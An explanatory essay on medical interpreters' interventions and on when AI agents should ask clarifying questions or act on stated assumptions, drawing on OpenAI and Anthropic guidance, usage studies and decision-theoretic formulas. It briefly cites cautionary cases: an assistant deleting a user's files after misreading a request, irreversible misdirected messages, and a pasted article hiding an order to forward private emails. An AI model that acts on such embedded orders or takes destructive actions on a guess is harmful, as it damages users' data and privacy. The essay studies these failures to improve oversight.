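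No professional interpreter took part, so the case can't show that one would have prevented the mistake. If the second account is right, the doctors thought they had understood. A Bolivian interpreter might have felt just as sure and not asked. NCIHC's draft guards against this by advising interpreters to ask patients about words whose meaning varies by region. The word also wasn't the only cause of the mistake. In the account quoted in Canopy's *Intoxicado*, the physical examination pointed to an overdose at first, too.

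The case of Rita Quintero, which Van Kempen also describes, is a stronger argument for letting interpreters speak up, because interpreters were involved. The authorities found Quintero on the streets of a Kansas town, oddly dressed and able to say only a few words of Spanish. Doctors decided she was mentally ill, and she spent 12 years in hospital, where staff occasionally called in Spanish interpreters to explain her treatment. But Quintero was a Tarahumara from Mexico who spoke Ramuri and knew little Spanish, and she wasn't mentally ill.

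An interpreter who only converted messages would have kept interpreting in Spanish. Under NCIHC's draft, an interpreter who suspects that the patient would be more comfortable in another language should ask the patient and then tell the medical staff. Any of the Spanish interpreters might have shortened Quintero's confinement by doing this, though Van Kempen doesn't record whether any of them tried.

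### The objection that interpreters filter what patients say

An interpreter who is allowed to decide what needs explaining may also start deciding what isn't worth passing on. Brad Davidson studied interpreters in a hospital's internal medicine interviews and concluded in 2000 that they took an active part in diagnosis, acting as gatekeepers for the institution by judging which of the patient's remarks were relevant. Elaine Hsieh reached a similar conclusion in 2007, describing interpreters as "co-diagnosticians". Some interpreters in Hsieh's research sought medical information on their own initiative, edited what people said to emphasise the medical content, and volunteered medical information to patients.

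Suppose a doctor asks a patient whether she has chest pain, and she replies with a long story about her sister's funeral in March. An interpreter in a hurry says, "Yes, since March." The doctor never learns about the funeral and can't tell that anything is missing.

Filtering is especially harmful when the way a patient talks is itself evidence. *I Know Hyena. Do you Know Hyena?*, a Swedish study of dementia assessments, found that interpreters' language skills and approach to their professional guidelines affected the assessment and could lead staff to misjudge a patient's cognitive abilities. If an interpreter tidies up a muddled answer, the doctor may miss a symptom. Most of the interpreters in the study had no authorisation or formal interpreter education, so some of the problems may come from poor training rather than too much freedom.

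According to the codes, however, interpreters have this power whether or not they are allowed to speak for themselves. In *Medical Interpreting Standards of Practice*, the International Medical Interpreters Association points out that the interpreter is often the only person present who understands both languages. The association therefore rejects the idea of the interpreter as a "black box converter" and limits how interpreters use their power. They should help the doctor and patient investigate a cultural difference, not "give the answer". What interpreters know about a culture is only a hypothesis about the person in front of them, who may not share its usual beliefs.

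This is a good defence of open intervention. An interpreter who says "The interpreter thinks there may be a misunderstanding" leaves the doctor and patient free to disagree. The accuracy rules in all these codes already forbid interpreters to silently drop or edit a patient's words, so interpreters were breaking the codes in much of what Davidson and Hsieh described. But the codes are hard to enforce, because they rely on interpreters to announce their own interventions, and a doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language can't tell when they fail to. Hospitals could check by recording some appointments, as Flores and colleagues did, and comparing what the patient said with what the doctor heard.

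## The case for agents that stop and ask when instructions are unclear

Court interpreters have to ask when they are in doubt. One position holds that AI agents should do much the same when they have a real doubt about what the user meant, stopping to ask before they do anything that depends on the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidance that partly supports this, although neither company wants its models to ask every time.

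### Why the user should settle it

An agent can search files and messages for clues to what the user meant. If two readings are still plausible after the search, only the user knows which one is right, and more skill at the task won't help the agent choose. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI lists this case separately from execution errors, where the assistant understands the task but makes a mistake in carrying it out. Better execution wouldn't have saved the files, because the assistant had misunderstood the request.

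A model that knows its user well might still predict the answer correctly. But the newest edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, published on 29 October 2026 and quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns against "a model that privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because the model would be replacing the person's judgement with its own. For example, someone who dictates an angry email might regret sending it. The model can point this out, but it shouldn't act as if the user has already changed their mind. On this view, even an accurate guess takes the decision away from the user. This argument is convincing for an email that could end a friendship, but much less convincing for a minor choice such as a font.

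Agents also work faster than people can check. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is long enough to delete a folder. The longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months before. A user who comes back after 45 minutes may find that the agent guessed wrong in the second minute and based the rest of its work on that guess.

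People also supervise complicated work less closely. Anthropic estimated that a human was involved in some way in 87% of the actions agents took on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the method sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. One likely reason for the drop is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If the user can't check every step, the agent has to point out the ones that need checking.

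Supporters therefore see an agent's decision to stop and ask as a form of oversight. A permission system can require approval for every deletion, but it can't distinguish a deletion the user wanted from one based on a misreading. A user who reviews the finished work sees the result but not where the agent guessed. Anthropic concludes that "agent-initiated stops are an important kind of oversight in deployed systems", alongside permissions and human monitoring. This kind of oversight works only if the agent has some doubt to notice, and the court interpreter who said "thunder" for a gunshot had none.

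The last argument for asking is that some actions can't be undone. OpenAI's 2025 edition mentions a text meant for a user's spouse that goes to an ex. Asking "Which Sam?" would have taken a few seconds, and no apology can unsend the message. Supporters can admit that most wrong guesses do little harm. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions, Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But that is still about 8,000 actions, and real incidents show that a single one can do serious damage. The case for asking is strongest for these actions, and an agent that asked only before them would rarely bother anyone.

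### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec rests on five values. OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, so its models should work out what people want instead of following instructions word for word (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Mowshowitz reports that when a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the plausible meanings if it can, and should ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with people who might not stand by their request after thinking it over.

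Users can now explicitly override the rule about controlling side effects, which they could not do in the previous edition. Mowshowitz regrets this, though it may make little practical difference, since users could already authorise risky actions. OpenAI also replaced the list of risks that contained the desktop example. The new list puts all failures that originate with the model in one category, so it no longer separates misunderstanding a task from carrying it out badly. Mowshowitz would have kept the two separate, and deciding when to ask requires that distinction, because a question to the user can prevent only the misunderstanding.

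OpenAI's 2025 edition spelled out the choice in more detail. The model should first try to fill gaps from context, files or the web, and turn to the user only if it was still uncertain. It should then weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. Unless that cost was too high or the task too unclear, it should normally make an attempt and tell the user what further information would help. Where an agent didn't know the user's goals, OpenAI told it to err on the side of caution and minimise irreversible costs. It gave worked examples:

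| Request | What OpenAI wanted the model to do |
|---|---|
| Help write a Valentine's card to a husband | Ask about tone and memories, since a generic card would be little use |
| Name popular colleges in Rochester | Assume Rochester, New York, and mention that there are others |
| Say who is on the Giants' roster | Ask which team, unless stored context shows which one the user supports |
| Translate some code, with nothing but code in the reply | Translate it without asking where the code will run |
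| Unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails | Offer to show the list first, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them |
| Book a whole business trip to London | List the dates, the assumptions and a $4,000 limit, and ask once before booking |

In the Rochester case, OpenAI marked asking "New York or Minnesota?" as a violation. The user loses almost nothing by reading a sentence about the wrong city. In the email case, by contrast, it marked starting to delete emails without showing the user which ones would be deleted as a violation. In the London example, the agent raises several doubts in one message and can then make the bookings without further questions, as long as it stays within what the user approved.

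OpenAI listed some situations in which the model should lean towards asking before any consequential action. An instruction may seem to conflict with what the user otherwise wants, or seem to contain a slip, such as a missing "not". It may also come from text of uncertain origin, such as an article the user pasted in without noticing that it ends with an order to forward private emails.

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. The January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, is more qualified. It says Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. During long tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid the delay of waiting for a person, such as asking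 the question while it continues other work, or making choices that the user can easily see and reverse. Anthropic considers a pause most worthwhile just before a destructive action.

Both companies want their models to ask when a doubt is consequential and to act when it is trivial, but neither gives a number for how much doubt is enough to justify asking. The rulebooks also don't show how the models behave. As Constantin notes, OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new edition of its rulebook.

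### How often Claude Code stops to ask

For Anthropic's study, researchers sorted 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by the complexity of the user's goal. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification "more than twice as often as on minimal-complexity tasks". Claude also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and that gap widened as tasks got harder, though the researchers gave no multiple for it.

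The researchers also drew a sample of 500,000 completed turns and had Claude identify why it had stopped. These were the commonest reasons, with the kind of stop each one seems to be:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Kind of stop |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Usually a clarifying question about preferences |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | A request for facts about the system |
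| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | A clarifying question |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | A request for something the agent needs to continue |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | A confirmation |

Only 13% of stops were plainly about an unclear request. The 35% in which Claude offered a choice of approaches are harder to judge. If a user asks for a faster website and Claude can either compress the images or rewrite the database code, it may learn by asking that the user can't tolerate changes to the database. Or the user may have no preference and may be using an agent to avoid making such decisions.

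The reasons people interrupted Claude suggest that it sometimes asked too little. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Claude could presumably have obtained some of this by asking, although some corrections may have been for ordinary coding mistakes. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% because the user had changed the requirements, which Claude could not have learned by asking earlier.

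Anthropic reads the rise in questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude works out a plan with the user before changing anything, may also affect the figures. A simpler explanation is that complex tasks contain more decisions, so even an agent that asked at a fixed fraction of decisions, chosen at random, would ask more questions on them. Ruling this out would require knowing whether the answers improved the work, which Anthropic didn't measure.

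The data are from late 2025 and early 2026, before the current models, and cover one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming. Claude classified the sessions, and the researchers could not read them to check its classifications because of privacy rules. The study is good evidence that an agent can stop fairly often and remain popular (Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026), but weak evidence that it stopped at the right times.

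### A robot that asks when two actions remain plausible

A method for robots called KnowNo turns "ask when in doubt" into an exact rule, which neither company's guidance does. *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with the example of a robot that is told to put the bowl in the microwave, in a kitchen with one plastic bowl and one metal bowl. A language model proposes several next actions, the program adds an option meaning "none of these", and the model assigns each option a probability. The robot discards the implausible options, then acts if exactly one remains or asks a person to choose if several do.

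The difficulty is deciding what counts as implausible, because a model's probabilities can be badly off. KnowNo sets the cut-off by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses practice cases with known answers to decide how many options to keep. Here is a small version with invented numbers:

1. The researchers give the model nine practice tasks and record the probability it assigned to the correct action in each. Suppose these are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10.
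2. They choose a success rate, say 80%. They multiply it by the number of practice tasks plus one, which gives 0.8 × 10 = 8.
3. They take the eighth-highest probability on the list, 0.30, as the cut-off. From now on the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30.
4. The robot gets the bowl instruction. The model gives the plastic bowl 0.48, the metal bowl 0.37, and everything else 0.15 in total. Two options pass, so the robot asks which bowl.
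5. On the next task the model gives one action 0.85 and another 0.12. Only one passes, so the robot acts.

The robot asks more questions when the target success rate is higher. If the researchers want 90% success, step 2 gives 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the cut-off falls to the ninth-highest probability, 0.10. Step 5 now keeps the option with 0.12, so the robot asks in that case too.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new task alongside the nine practice tasks by the probability the model gave each task's correct action. If the new task comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places. If it ranks in the top eight, its correct action has a probability of at least 0.30 and is kept as an option. The correct action is therefore among the options at least 80% of the time, and the robot will choose it as long as the person answers correctly when asked. The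 guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a model with poor probabilities ends up with a low cut-off, keeps more options and has to ask more often.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on simulated and physical robots, using instructions that were unclear about positions, quantities or the user's preferences. KnowNo reached the chosen success rates with 10% to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with. The argument about ranks doesn't depend on the model, so it also applies to today's language models, which are much stronger than those of 2023.

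KnowNo's guarantee depends on the practice tasks. A cut-off set in an office kitchen guarantees nothing in a workshop, and people keep giving software agents new kinds of work. The 80% success target is also an average. A robot could succeed at 95% of its routine tasks and only 20% of the rare dangerous ones and still meet it, because KnowNo counts a misplaced sponge and a metal bowl in a running microwave as one failure each. With enough practice cases, a developer could reduce this problem by calibrating dangerous actions separately and setting a higher success rate for them.

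### Asking when a mistake would be final

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) deals with cases where a mistake can be catastrophic. Most mathematical guarantees for learning systems depend on the system being able to try things, fail and improve, which it can't do if one failure ends everything. In the paper's model, an agent takes a long series of actions, and its chance of getting through the whole series is the product of each action's chance of avoiding catastrophe. At 99.9% per action, an agent has only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 actions. It can consult a mentor, who shows what to do in the current situation, but the aim is to do so rarely.

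A discouraging proof shows that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor questions at a constant rate forever or face near-certain catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour has no pattern the agent could learn, past answers don't help it in the next situation, so acting without asking is always risky.

The encouraging result depends on two further assumptions. The mentor's strategy must belong to a family that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. What the mentor did in one situation must also be nearly as safe in similar situations. Plaut and colleagues then give an algorithm that asks the mentor when the current situation is too different from those in which the mentor has approved the action. As the number of steps grows, the share on which the algorithm asks approaches zero, and so does the gap between its chance of avoiding catastrophe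 and the mentor's.

This answers the common complaint that cautious agents would have to ask forever. Under these assumptions, an agent asks a lot while everything is unfamiliar, then less and less. But the agent only becomes about as safe as its mentor, so a careless user will train a careless agent. The assumption about similar situations also fits written instructions badly. "Delete the drafts" and "Don't delete the drafts" are almost identical but call for opposite actions. An agent would need to measure similarity by what the instructions mean, so it would still have to understand them.

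### The objection that users stop reading the questions

A question protects the user only if the user reads it. OpenAI warned in 2025 that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could train users to approve everything automatically. An agent that asks too often might then be more dangerous than one that never asks, because the user would assume its actions had been checked, and the agent would treat them as approved.

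Anthropic's figures make the worry credible. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some of these users were just changing a setting they had never wanted, but many people evidently do get tired of approving actions.

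Supporters of asking can reasonably reply that most of this evidence concerns confirmations. A user can click "yes" to "Proceed with cancellation?" without thinking, but has to choose between options when asked "The budget review or the supplier call?", though a tired user could still pick whichever comes first. Turning off approvals in Claude Code also doesn't mean that users stop supervising it. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic takes this to mean that people shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong, and advises regulators against requiring approval for every action. Experienced users may also be giving Claude harder tasks, which need more correction, so the rise doesn't prove that they watch more closely.

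The reply works only if the agent rarely asks. OpenAI's London example shows one way to do this. The agent settles the main doubts in a single message before spending any money, then returns to the user only if it needs to go beyond what they agreed. A user who hasn't already dismissed many trivial prompts is more likely to read what the agent sends.

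## The case for agents that act on stated assumptions and accept correction

An agent can avoid most questions by picking the most plausible reading of a request, telling the user what it has assumed and carrying on. The user can then correct the assumption if it is wrong. Supporters of this approach accept that agents will sometimes guess wrong, but argue that correcting a visible mistake usually takes users less effort than answering questions in advance.

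### Why a result can be better than a question

Users can undo most of what agents do, and agents can often arrange their work so it is easier to undo. A coding agent can work on a separate copy of the program, so nothing reaches customers until someone approves it. If the user wanted something else, they can discard the copy and lose only the agent's time and running costs.

I think the best argument for acting on stated assumptions is that a draft can expose a misunderstanding the agent doesn't know about. An agent can only ask about doubts it has noticed. But a user who asks for a summary of the third-quarter figures and gets a page about sales sees at once that the agent should have covered costs.

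Users often don't know what they want until they see it. A user who is asked whether a chart should show weekly or monthly figures has to imagine both. If the agent makes the weekly chart, the user can see whether it is too jagged to read. The agent can also find the answers to many questions in the files. If every other page of a website writes dates the same way, the agent has no reason to ask which format to use on a new page.

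### Five ways to carry on without asking first

| Method | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Look the answer up | Files, messages or earlier work contain it | The records are out of date, or the user wants a change |
| Choose the reading that is easiest to undo | One reading hides or adds something and the other destroys something | The cautious reading leaves the job undone |
| State the assumption and continue | One reading is clearly likelier, and the user will see the note | A lot of later work depends on the assumption |
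| Give results for several readings | There are two or three readings, each quick to carry out | The readings multiply, or each result takes long to check |
| Leave the doubtful part until last | The rest of the job doesn't depend on it | Everything else follows from it |

Suppose a programmer types, "Dates on the reports page are wrong. Fix them and clean up the old reports." An agent could use all five methods:

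1. It looks up what "wrong" means. The project's list of known faults includes a complaint from a customer in Sydney whose reports carry yesterday's date, because the page shows everyone London time.
2. It could rewrite the dates stored in the database or change how the page displays them. It changes the display, which the programmer can reverse by restoring one file.
3. It assumes that readers should see their own local time. It says so in its final message, and names the setting to change if the company prefers a single time zone.
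4. Nothing shows whether the programmer wants the hour as well as the date, so the agent attaches a picture of the page each way.
5. "Clean up" could mean delete, archive or hide, and "old" could mean anything. The agent leaves this until last, lists the reports that are more than two years old, and asks whether to archive them.

The programmer gets one question and a list to consult when answering it, and the dates are already fixed. If the agent had asked about every doubt at the start, it would have sent four or five questions, some of them hard to answer without seeing the page.

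### What OpenAI and Anthropic recommend

OpenAI publishes prompting guides with sample instructions that developers can paste into their own products. For developers who wanted fewer clarifying questions, its *GPT-5 prompting guide* suggested the instruction "Never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty". The agent should instead work out the most reasonable approach and continue. OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding* offers a similar instruction because "you can always adjust later". The agent should record its assumptions for the user to read after it finishes.

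OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) includes a sample prompt that tells coding agents to be "extremely biased for action" and to go ahead when an instruction is somewhat ambiguous. If the user asks "should we do x?" and the agent thinks so, it should do x. But the same guide forbids an agent that books restaurant tables from guessing a missing name or time. A likely reason for the difference is that a coding agent can find clues in the code, while a booking agent that doesn't know the guest's name has nothing to base a guess on. The danger of an irreversible mistake doesn't fully explain it, because people can usually cancel a table.

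OpenAI's later advice, for GPT-5.6, is more cautious. It recommended that agents asked for an answer, a review or a plan respond without changing anything, so "should we do x?" would now get only an answer. An agent asked to fix something could make local changes within the scope of the request without checking first, but it should get confirmation before buying anything, taking destructive actions, changing outside systems or greatly expanding the job.

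According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the GPT-6 Astra model is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made assumptions, and it may stop when the user expects it to keep going. OpenAI offers prompts to counter this, including one that instructs the agent to finish all the work it already has permission for before it asks, so that the user approves "a concrete, reviewable result". For example, an agent building a website would write and test the whole site, then ask whether to publish it.

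OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, for the models it released in November 2026, recommends that agents make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and state them. An agent should stop to clarify only if it is stuck, the scope of the task changes significantly, the user needs to make a decision, or the next action is irreversible or destructive. Developers can also add a tool that lets the agent ask a question and keep doing work that doesn't depend on the answer. With that tool, the agent in the example could have asked about the old reports at the start and fixed the dates while it waited.

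These guides show what OpenAI recommends, but they are weak evidence that acting on assumptions gives better results. The prompts are optional, and OpenAI wrote many of them to counter particular models' habits. The condition about decisions the user needs to make also leaves the hardest judgement, identifying those decisions, to the agent.

Anthropic's *System Prompts* is a public record of the instructions the company gives Claude at the start of every conversation in its apps. The April 2026 version for Claude Opus 4.7 says that a person who leaves out minor details typically wants "a reasonable attempt now, not to be interviewed first". An earlier version told Claude to try to address a query, "even if ambiguous", before asking for clarification, and to avoid asking more than one question per response. The instructions don't apply when developers build their own agents on Claude. They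 mostly govern chat, where a wrong guess often means only that the user reads an unhelpful answer.

### Early evidence from computers that misheard people

Researchers studied a similar choice about twenty years ago, when telephone booking systems often couldn't make out what callers said. A system could ask the caller to repeat it or find some way to carry on.

Skantze, in *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies* (2003), examined what people do in that position. Eight users each had to find their way around a simulated campus with directions from a human operator, who couldn't see where they were. The operators couldn't hear the users either. They read the output of a speech recogniser with a word error rate of about 42%. Over 40 conversations, operators who couldn't understand a remark reacted in three ways, about equally often:

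- They admitted it, for example by saying "Please repeat what you said."
- They carried on giving directions.
- They asked a new question about the user's surroundings. When "I pass the wooden house now" came out as "yes crossing address now", the operator asked, "Can you see a restaurant sign?"

Only the new questions sped up recovery. Operators failed to understand significantly fewer of the remarks that followed these questions, while after the other two reactions they understood about as much as usual. Asking about landmarks probably led users to choose words that the recogniser knew, and helped the operator make sense of a garbled reply. *Exploring non-understanding recovery*, Skantze's fuller account, rules out shorter answers as the explanation, because answers to the questions averaged 8.6 words, compared with 7.4 after an operator admitted not understanding.

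The more often operators admitted that they hadn't understood, the worse users thought they had done at the task. The failures to understand did not themselves have this effect, and users said afterwards that the operators had almost always understood them.

This only partly supports acting on a guess. Operators who carried on understood no more of what came next, and the most successful reaction was to ask a question about the task instead of the user's words. Users were also content partly because they didn't know how little the operators understood. On a campus, the operator soon learns from the next landmark whether a guess was wrong, but an agent editing a database may get no such signal.

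Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, tested a computer system that took bookings for conference rooms by phone. In all, 46 people used it in 449 sessions. For one group, whenever the system couldn't interpret a remark, it picked one of ten responses at random. The researchers counted a recovery if it then correctly understood the caller's next remark. These are six of the ten:

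| Response | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Move on to a different question | 64.4% |
| Explain the situation and what the caller can say | 58.5% |
| Repeat the system's question | 49.2% |
| Ask the caller to rephrase | 48.6% |
| Ask the caller to repeat | 33.7% |
| Stay silent | 31.2% |

If the system missed the answer to "Would you like a small room or a large one?", for example, it could move on by offering a particular room with space for 20 people, which the caller could accept or refuse. The offer worked like a draft, because the caller's reaction would show what they wanted.

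Bohus and Rudnicky attribute the result to errors leading to more errors. Callers became frustrated after a failure, and whatever had caused it, such as an accent or an unknown phrase, was still there. A new question could avoid the problem. However, the system could move on only where it had another route to a booking, and those may have been easier points in the conversation. Moving on also did better than the full explanation, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

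For a second group of callers, a researcher listened in and chose the response. Asking for a repeat then worked 53.0% of the time instead of 33.7%. Repeating helps if a door slammed while the caller was speaking, but not if the caller used a phrase the system didn't know. Asking for a repeat could therefore work better when used at the right moment.

Typed instructions reach today's agents intact, so these recovery rates don't carry over to them. Still, people working on a shared task can often make progress without settling exactly what someone said. *Exploring non-understanding recovery* describes experiments by Schlangen and Fernández in which pairs of people talked over bursts of noise. With the same amount of noise, they asked for clarification much more often when one was dictating to the other than when they were solving a problem together. Exact words matter in dictation, but a programmer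 who asks for a page to be fixed cares mainly about getting it fixed.

### Unread notes, growing errors and final actions

Stating an assumption protects the user only if the user reads it. In the setup OpenAI describes for GPT-6.2, an agent's progress notes collapse once its final answer appears, so the user may never see an assumption the agent mentioned halfway through. OpenAI's sample prompt therefore requires a final answer that makes sense without the notes. Defenders of acting on stated assumptions can add that the agent should put its main assumption near the top of that answer, and that users look at results even when they skip the explanation.

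Acting on a stated assumption and accepting correction works when the user can see the choice in the result, such as a date on a web page. It doesn't work when the result hides the choice, such as whether a sales total includes refunded orders. If the user doesn't read the assumption about refunds, a wrong total could reach the board, which is worse than the delay from an unread question.

Errors can also build on one another. In the room-booking study, Bohus and Rudnicky estimated that misunderstandings, where the system acted on a wrong interpretation, hurt the chances of success 2.24 times as much as remarks the system detected it hadn't understood. A system that detects the problem can at least try something else. Defenders reply that an agent can save its work at intervals, confine an assumption to one setting and postpone work that depends on it. Users can also correct an agent midway.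 OpenAI says GPT-6 users can send new instructions during a task without losing the work already finished.

That reply works well when the user is watching or the job splits easily into parts, but it helps little when the user leaves the agent to work alone.

Defenders mostly agree that agents should check with the user before taking actions that nobody can undo. The Decoder's *Prompting GPT-5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications* reports that even for GPT-5, OpenAI's guide recommended that agents hand control back to the user more readily for payments than for searches, and take more care when deleting files than when searching text. An agent can still do nearly all the work first, by drafting the email without sending it or filling the shopping basket without placing the order.

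But the agent has to recognise which steps are hard to undo. Saving a file is harmless on most projects, but on some it publishes the file automatically. Whether a mistake can be reversed also depends on how soon someone reads the agent's note stating its assumption. A shop can correct a wrong price on its website in seconds, but customers may already have bought at that price.

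## The case for weighing each question's expected benefit against its cost

A third position is that an agent should have no default. Before each possible question, it should estimate how much the answer would improve what it does next, and ask only if that improvement outweighs the user's trouble in answering. In its 2025 rulebook, OpenAI told its models to make roughly this comparison but gave them no way to calculate it. Decision theory provides a way with the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it.

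### From weather forecasts to clarifying questions

Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) argued that the value of information depends on the consequences of a decision as well as the probabilities. A weather forecast removes the same uncertainty for a farmer about to cut hay and someone who plans to stay indoors, but it is useful only to the farmer.

Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied this kind of reasoning to software that shares control with its user. His example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar with its best guess filled in. Each option has one value if the user wants the service and another if they don't. Here are some invented values:

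| What the program does | User wants the calendar | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the calendar | 1.0 | 0 |
| Asks | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Does nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With these values, the program should do nothing if the probability is below 25%, ask if it is between 25% and 75%, and open the calendar if it is higher. If the user is concentrating on something else and the value of a needless question falls to 0.4, the range for asking shrinks to between 40% and about 67%. Users of LookOut could set the values themselves or set the two cut-offs directly.

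Horvitz also advised that software should do less, but do it correctly, when the details are uncertain. When LookOut couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it showed the user the whole week.

In *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (2000), Paek and Horvitz extended the approach to spoken conversation. Their prototype receptionist for Microsoft's campus had to allow for the chance that it had misheard or misunderstood a visitor, or had overheard a remark meant for someone else. It compared the expected value of carrying out the request with the expected value of asking the visitor to repeat it or confirm a guess ("You want a shuttle, right?"). If users kept correcting a system of this kind, it treated its own guesses as less reliable.

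These systems mostly had to decide whether to ask. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, studied which question to ask. In their example, someone on a help forum can't configure a computer and hasn't said which version of the Ubuntu operating system it runs. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question. The make of the wifi card probably doesn't matter, and a question that names one exact version will probably get a "no", which provides little information. For each question, their program multiplies the probability of each possible answer by how useful the post would be with that answer added, then adds up the results.

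The researchers trained the program on about 62,000 forum posts and had experts judge ten candidate questions for each of 500 other posts. In 27.7% of cases, at least one of two experts had picked the program's top choice as the best question. The rate was 25.2% for a similar neural network without the expected-benefit calculation and 17.5% for random choice. When the researchers removed the question a forum member had actually asked, the differences between the neural networks were no longer statistically significant, so the evidence for the calculation itself is modest. The program also didn't account for the burden of asking, so it could rank questions but not determine whether any were worth asking.

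### What a question is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give formulas for both choices and a way for a language model to fill them in. The first is the value of acting now:

V(b) = the highest value, over all actions a, of Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

Here θ (theta) is something the user might mean, b(θ) is the probability the agent gives that meaning, and U(θ, a) is the value of taking action a if the user meant θ. For each action, the agent multiplies the action's value under each possible meaning by the probability of that meaning, then adds the results, as the sign Σ indicates. It picks the action with the highest total.

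The second formula gives the expected value of acting after the user has answered question q:

V_post(b, q) = Σ p(y) × V(b′)

Here y is a possible answer, p(y) is its probability, and b′ stands for the agent's revised beliefs after hearing it. The agent doesn't know which answer it will get, so it works out the best action after each one and takes the average, weighted by probability. The value of the question is the difference:

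VoI(q) = V_post(b, q) − V(b)

The agent asks a question q only if its value of information, VoI(q), is greater than the cost of asking, c. When several questions meet this condition, the agent asks the one with the highest net value, updates its beliefs and repeats the calculation. It acts when no question is worth its cost.

| Quantity | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| b(θ), the current beliefs | The language model states a probability for each candidate reading |
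| p(y), the chance of each answer | The model predicts how a user with each intention would reply, and the program weights the predictions by b(θ) |
| b′, the revised beliefs | The program adds the imagined answer to the conversation, and the model states its probabilities again |
| U(θ, a), the value of each outcome | The researchers set it |
| c, the cost of a question | The researchers set it |

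Dong and colleagues restrict the agent to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, because it couldn't list every possible reply to an open one.

Suppose a user with two meetings on Thursday types "cancel my Thursday meeting." The agent estimates a 0.8 probability that they mean the supplier call and 0.2 that they mean the budget review. Cancelling the right meeting is worth 10 and cancelling the wrong one is worth −30.

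1. Cancelling the supplier call is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2. Cancelling the budget review is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−30) = −22. The best the agent can do without asking is therefore 2.
2. If it asks "Which meeting do you mean?" and the user answers clearly, it will cancel the right one, which is worth 10 whichever meeting that is.
3. The question is worth 10 − 2 = 8, so the agent should ask if the cost to the user is less than 8.

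Now suppose the user can easily undo a wrong cancellation by restoring the meeting, so the corrected outcome is still worth 6. Acting now is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, and the question is worth only 0.8. If a question costs 1, the agent should ask in the first case and act in the second, even though it is equally unsure in both. People who want agents to ask tend to have cases like the first in mind, while people who want them to act tend to think of cases like the second.

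### A shorter rule

In a case like this, let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is right, R the value of a right action and W the value of a wrong one. Acting now has an expected value of pR + (1 − p)W, and acting after a clear answer is worth R. The expected benefit of asking is the difference, (1 − p) × (R − W). The agent should therefore ask if the chance of error times the loss from error exceeds the cost of asking.

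The loss is the gap between the right and wrong outcomes. For the Thursday meeting, the loss is 40, not 30, and 0.2 × 40 is still 8. In the reversible version, the loss is 4, and 0.2 × 4 is 0.8.

The rule also shows why a fixed cut-off, such as asking whenever the agent is less than 90% sure, works badly across different tasks. If a question costs 1, the agent should ask about the irreversible cancellation unless it is at least 97.5% sure, but 75% is enough for the reversible one. With the 90% cut-off, it would skip a useful question about the irreversible cancellation when it was 95% sure, and ask a needless one about the reversible cancellation when it was 80% sure.

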